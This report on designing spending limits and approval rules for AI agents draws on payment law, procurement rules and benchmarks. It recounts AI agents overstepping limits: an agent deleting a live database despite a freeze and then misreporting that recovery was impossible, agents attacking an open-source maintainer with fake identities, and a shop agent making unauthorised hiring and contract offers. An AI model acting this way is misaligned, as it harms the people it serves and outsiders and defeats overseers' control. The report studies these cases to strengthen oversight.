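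- The customer's earlier remote payments since the last authentication add up to no more than €100.
- The customer has made no more than five such payments since then.

The choice of limit affects how much a customer can spend without authentication. Read literally, both limits count only earlier payments. If each payment is €30, a provider using the €100 limit could let the fourth through, because the first three total €90, but would have to check the fifth. The customer could spend €120 before that check. Under the five-payment limit, six payments could go through, for a total of €180. Providers don't have to use the exemption, so they can be stricter.

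Both counts restart when the customer authenticates, which for some purposes works better than restarting them each calendar month. With a monthly cap of $1,500, an AI agent could spend $1,500 on January 31 and another $1,500 the next day. If the cap applied to all spending since the manager's last sign-off, the agent would have to ask before spending the second $1,500.

A cumulative limit must also specify whose payments it covers. In *Application of the Low Value Transaction Limits*, a question to the European Banking Authority, a bank asked whether the limits apply to an account as a whole or separately to its owner and each person the owner has authorized. It also asked whether card payments and bank transfers count together. A company with several AI agents faces the same problem. If five agents each have a monthly cap of $1,500 and draw on one account, together they can spend $7,500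 a month.

The exemption is only a partial model for sign-off. Authentication mainly checks that the person paying is the account holder, whereas an agent asks for sign-off to find out whether its principal wants a particular purchase. The law also has to set one rule for millions of customers, so the €30 limit is the same for a student and a millionaire. An AI agent that knows its principal can fit the limit more closely to that person.

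The EU is replacing the payment law that the exemption is based on. Berryman (2026), in *Two EU sites, two clocks*, reports that the Council, which represents the member governments, adopted its position on the new Payment Services Regulation on October 29 by 27 votes to none. The regulation was not yet law as of November 2 because the European Parliament still had to vote at second reading.

The lawyers Zammit and Savona write that the agreed text keeps exemptions for low-value payments and gives the EBA the task of updating the technical standards. The €30 and €100 figures could therefore change.

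The Italian news agency Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor reported in *Ue* that the regulation's measures will start to apply 18 to 21 months after official publication. Even if the regulation were published before the end of 2026, the new rules would not apply before mid-2028, and providers can keep using the present limits until then.

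## How a monetary limit fails and how to notice

A company's spending caps can fail even if they are well chosen. An AI agent may do serious harm without paying for anything, or lose money in ways that a cap on payments does not count. Small payments can add up unnoticed, and the person asked to sign off on a request may approve it without reading it.

### Harm that costs nothing to cause

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of an online community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app on Replit, a platform where an AI agent writes the code. On about the ninth day, the agent deleted his live database. It held records of 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies, according to Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database*. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) reports that Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes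 and told the agent not to change any code without permission.

Lemkin had spent more than $600 on Replit in a few days. A spending limit would have tracked that money but missed the deletion, which incurred no charge.

The agent then told Lemkin that recovery was impossible. The Stack, a technology news site, points out that Replit's documentation described how to restore a project, including its database, to an earlier state. Replit did recover the data, according to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. Since the asking rule depends on what the principal can't get back, an AI agent that is wrong about recovery will also be wrong about when to ask. Lemkin's agent overstated the loss, but an agent that wrongly assumed there was a backup might delete a database without asking.

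The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, recorded a different kind of harm in July 2026. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. In 10 of the runs, AI agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to an open-source project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safety filters, and it cannot yet say how likely such behavior is elsewhere.

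Even a perfect estimate of the principal's losses would not have included this danger, because the people at risk were outsiders. Asking AISI to sign off would not have solved the problem either, since AISI had no right to approve an attack on someone else's project. An AI agent should ask before it permanently deletes its principal's data, but it should never attack a stranger's software, even with approval.

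Disclosing a secret can also be free. When an upload to an internal drive failed at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, the company's coding agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. An automated check stopped it, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Judges and legislators have also had to account for stakes that aren't measured in dollars. The Supreme Court cited no sum in *Gonzales v. Oregon*, and two of the three tests in the Congressional Review Act have no dollar figure. A company can find what a monetary limit on its AI agent would miss before anything goes wrong by listing every tool the agent has and marking those that can delete data, publish material or contact outsiders without a payment.

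A person should check the list. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) used a language model to sort tools by their consequences, then simulated a ban on each type of action. The bans missed 14 percent of the tools they should have stopped. The test set deliberately included ambiguous tools, so the error rate might be lower on an ordinary set of tools.

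### Agents that manage money badly

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI agents, let a Claude model nicknamed Claudius run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claudius started with $1,000 and ended with less than $800, according to Gadget Review's *Claude AI Tried Running a Shop and Failed Spectacularly*. Anthropic traced the steepest fall to a large purchase of metal cubes, which Claudius sold at a loss. Claudius also gave away goods and discount codes when employees asked for them, and it passed up an offer of $100 for soft drinks that cost $15 online.

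A cap on purchases might have limited the order for cubes, but it would not have stopped the discounts, because selling at a loss doesn't require the shop to make a payment. It would have been better for the owner to watch the combined value of the shop's cash and stock, which falls in both cases.

Later that year, Claudius ran a vending machine in the newsroom of The Wall Street Journal. PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* reports that Claudius started with $1,000 and could place orders of up to $80 each. An agent with that limit can spend the whole balance in 13 orders, and the limit doesn't restrict what it gives away. OECD's *AI-Run Vending Machines Suffer Financial Losses and Manipulation in Real-World Trials* (2025), an AI-generated summary, reports that users talked the project's agents into giving away stock and that losses exceeded $1,000.

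Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that weeks with a loss largely disappeared in the second phase of the office experiment, after the company introduced newer models and better tools. Claudius had no access to a payment system, so a human had to check every purchase. Anthropic also required Claudius to research prices and delivery times before quoting them to customers, and counts this among the most effective changes.

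An AI manager was less useful. After Anthropic put a second agent in charge of Claudius, discounts fell by about 80 percent and the number of free items halved. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, so some of the losses moved to another category. The manager refused more than a hundred requests to treat customers leniently, but it approved about eight times as many. Anthropic notes that both agents ran on the same model and shared many weaknesses.

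The manager's arithmetic was also unreliable. One of its messages listed revenue of $2,649.20 against a target of $15,000, with $12,287.25 remaining. The correct remainder was $12,350.80. The error of about $64 did no damage here, but a company should use ordinary software to keep the running total.

*BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has since tested more directly whether AI agents can predict their spending. The study ran five models without a budget and recorded the cost. It then replayed each run up to a certain step and asked the same model to estimate a range for the remaining cost or declare the task impossible. In one of the four settings, a simulated warehouse, the model bought and allocated stock over 24 weeks within limits on money, time and space.

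In the warehouse setting, the true figure fell within the predicted range only 17 to 50 percent of the time, depending on the model. In all four settings, every model underestimated the remaining cost more often than it overestimated it. On runs that eventually failed, the models still predicted success more than 70 percent of the time after using 60 percent of the budget. A company that relies on its AI agent to warn of overspending will therefore tend to get the warning too late.

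Simple arithmetic often predicted the warehouse's dollar costs about as well as the models did. The calculation divides spending so far by the rounds completed, then multiplies by the rounds left. If an agent has spent $300 in three of twelve rounds, it will probably spend another $900. A company could run this check automatically and require sign-off when the projected total exceeds the budget.

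Changing the budget does not necessarily improve an agent's choices. *EcoAgent-Bench* (2026) gave GPT-5.4 115 questions that called for an expensive research step, which cost about 322 units. The model never took the step on a budget of 202 units, which could not cover it, but it also took it only once on a budget of 370 and three times on 644. On 72 other tasks, where cheap evidence was enough, a Gemini model bought the expensive step 1.4 percent of the time on budgets of 90 and 240 units, but 19.4 percent of the time on 480. On the budget of 90, the Gemini model spent an average of 116 units and a Claude model spent 122, so the stated budget did not limit their spending.

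AI agents are also inconsistent about asking before risky steps. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten models on 156 short scenarios, many in pairs meant to differ in only one feature. Raising the stakes made some models much less likely to act without asking, by up to 65 percentage points, but had no effect on others. Some of these pairs also differed in something besides the stakes, so the exact figures are uncertain.

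Every model asked first less often when it carried out a task with tools than when it judged an action someone else proposed. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask in 47.5 percent of its judgments but only 4.2 percent of the tasks. The two settings differed in several ways, so Pochampally can't say what caused the drop. A company should still test an AI agent on a realistic task, because the agent may say it would ask first and then act without asking.

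### One purchase split into many

US government purchasing officials can use a simplified procedure, usually a charge card, for purchases up to the "micro-purchase threshold". That threshold rose from $10,000 to $15,000 on October 1, 2025 (Federal Register, 2025), though some types of purchase, such as construction, have different limits. The law requires an inflation adjustment every five years, according to the law firm Pillsbury, so the threshold should roughly keep pace with prices.

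An official could get around the threshold by dividing a large purchase into small ones. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *13.003 Policy* (2025) forbids splitting a requirement above the threshold "merely" to avoid the rules for larger purchases. If an office needs 20 laptops at $900 each, it has a single requirement of $18,000, and splitting it into two orders of $9,000 would break the rule. An office that buys ten laptops in March and discovers in June that it needs ten more has not split a requirement.

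The word "merely" makes the official's motive important. That suits people who might be trying to avoid paperwork, but an AI agent can split a purchase by accident, for example by retrying a failed request repeatedly and paying a few cents each time. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed cases of AI agents exceeding their budgets, drawn from public reports about 21 software projects. According to Khan, a single retry loop can cost thousands of dollars before anyone notices. Because Khan searched for failures, the collection does not show how common they are.

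A rule for AI agents should therefore add up payments that serve the same need, whatever the reason for splitting them. The company can require the agent to label each payment with its task, and can limit retries. It should also check its records for repeated payments to one seller, or for unusually many payments just below the limit.

### Many agents, each under its limit

Suppose a company gives each of its 300 employees an AI agent that can spend up to $50 without approval. One morning a shared software tool stops working, and every agent buys a $45 replacement. No agent has exceeded its limit, but the company has spent $13,500.

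The asking rule would not have prevented this if each agent had considered only its own purchase. With a 95 percent chance of approval and no refund, each agent's expected loss was $2.25, less than the $4 cost of a question. The company's expected loss was $675, and one question could have settled the matter. The pollution permits in *Utility Air* added up in a similar way.

The company would see the problem in its total spending, or in a sudden run of identical purchases, but not in any one agent's account. It could set a shared budget and send requests for the same product to one person.

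A shared budget needs careful programming. If $60 remains and ten agents check the balance at the same moment, each may go on to spend $50, for a total of $500. When Khan tested for this kind of error, agents working in parallel exceeded the shared budget in all 30 runs. They never exceeded it when Khan locked the counter so that only one agent could use it at a time.

*Concordat* (2026) describes another solution, in which an agent that hands work to a helper also hands over part of its own budget, so the two can't spend the same money. But an early version of the software accepted negative amounts. An agent could have given a helper an allowance of minus $100 and increased its own by $100. The developers fixed this in the next version.

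### Approval without reading

A low limit may produce so many requests that people stop reading them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue.

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97 percent of its permission prompts. Most of those requests are probably safe, so the figure alone does not prove carelessness. To test for it, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

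Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, because it published these results to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automated check. The testers also might have been more careful if they had been working on their own projects. But they caught only 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands, so even after a large correction for these problems, most of the dangerous commands would still have been approved.

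If people check purchases in the same way, lowering a limit can reduce protection. Suppose an AI agent must ask a person about any purchase over $200. It makes ten requests in a day, and the last is for an unwanted $2,000 purchase that nobody can reverse. If the person has a 17 percent chance of refusing that purchase, asking prevents an average loss of $340. If the company lowers the limit to $20, the agent makes another 50 requests before the large one, and the chance of refusal falls to 5 percent, so asking prevents an average loss of only $100. If one of the 50 small purchases was an unwanted $100 order, asking about it prevents at most another $17 in losses on average.

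Yan's experiment covered purchases and other everyday actions. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action. In another, an automated reviewer handled some actions and referred the rest to the participants. The third group first wrote their own rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories. The table shows how often participants approved some of the unrequested actions when the system asked them.

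| Unrequested action | Asked about every action | After automated review | Under their own "ask" rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

The people who answered the most requests were the strictest, so fewer requests do not guarantee closer attention. But 18 requests may be too few to cause fatigue. The third group's figures are also hard to compare with the other groups', because its members saw only actions that their own rules sent back to them.

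A company can measure a principal's attention by occasionally inserting a harmless test request that the principal should refuse, as Anthropic did. If the principal approves it, the company should send fewer requests or change what it asks about. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans it presents, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. This may be because people read plans more carefully, but a plan also contains more to disagree with.

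An automated check can do some of the work. In the same study, Anthropic's check blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands. The human testers caught only six that it missed, so a human and the check together would have caught just under 90 percent. However, the AI manager in Project Vend approved about eight of every nine requests for leniency, so a company should test an automated reviewer before relying on it.

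### Which failures need a list

A better number can fix failures caused by counting the wrong thing. If a company adds up payments for the same need across all its agents, it can catch both the split order and the 300 identical purchases. A higher limit can help when the principal receives too many requests to read. Tracking cash and stock can show that an agent is selling at a loss, but only after the losses have begun.

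No dollar limit would have protected Lemkin's database or the open-source project. A company needs a list of actions that require sign-off regardless of cost, including permanently deleting data, disclosing private information, and changing the agent's own limits.

Hiring and unusual contracts also belong on the list. Claudius offered an employee a security job at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage, although it had no authority to hire. It was also ready, with its AI manager's approval, to agree on a price for 400 pounds of onions to be bought months later. The deal was worth only about $260, but a 1958 law bans such contracts.

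Some systems already work this way. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a scientific computing platform that by default requires approval whenever an AI agent submits a job, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends blocking forbidden actions first, then allowing low-risk ones automatically and sending the rest to a person. It sorts actions by whether anyone can undo them and how much damage they could do.

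AI agents are fairly good at following explicit rules. Pochampally gave three models written policies on when to ask, and they made the right choice at least 97 percent of the time. But those were short, invented cases, and Lemkin's agent broke an explicit instruction. The company should therefore enforce the list with software the agent can't override.

The list should also be short, and not every rule should be set to "ask". Yan's participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. They chose "never" for only 16 rules, but those rules blocked 31 unrequested actions without prompting anyone.
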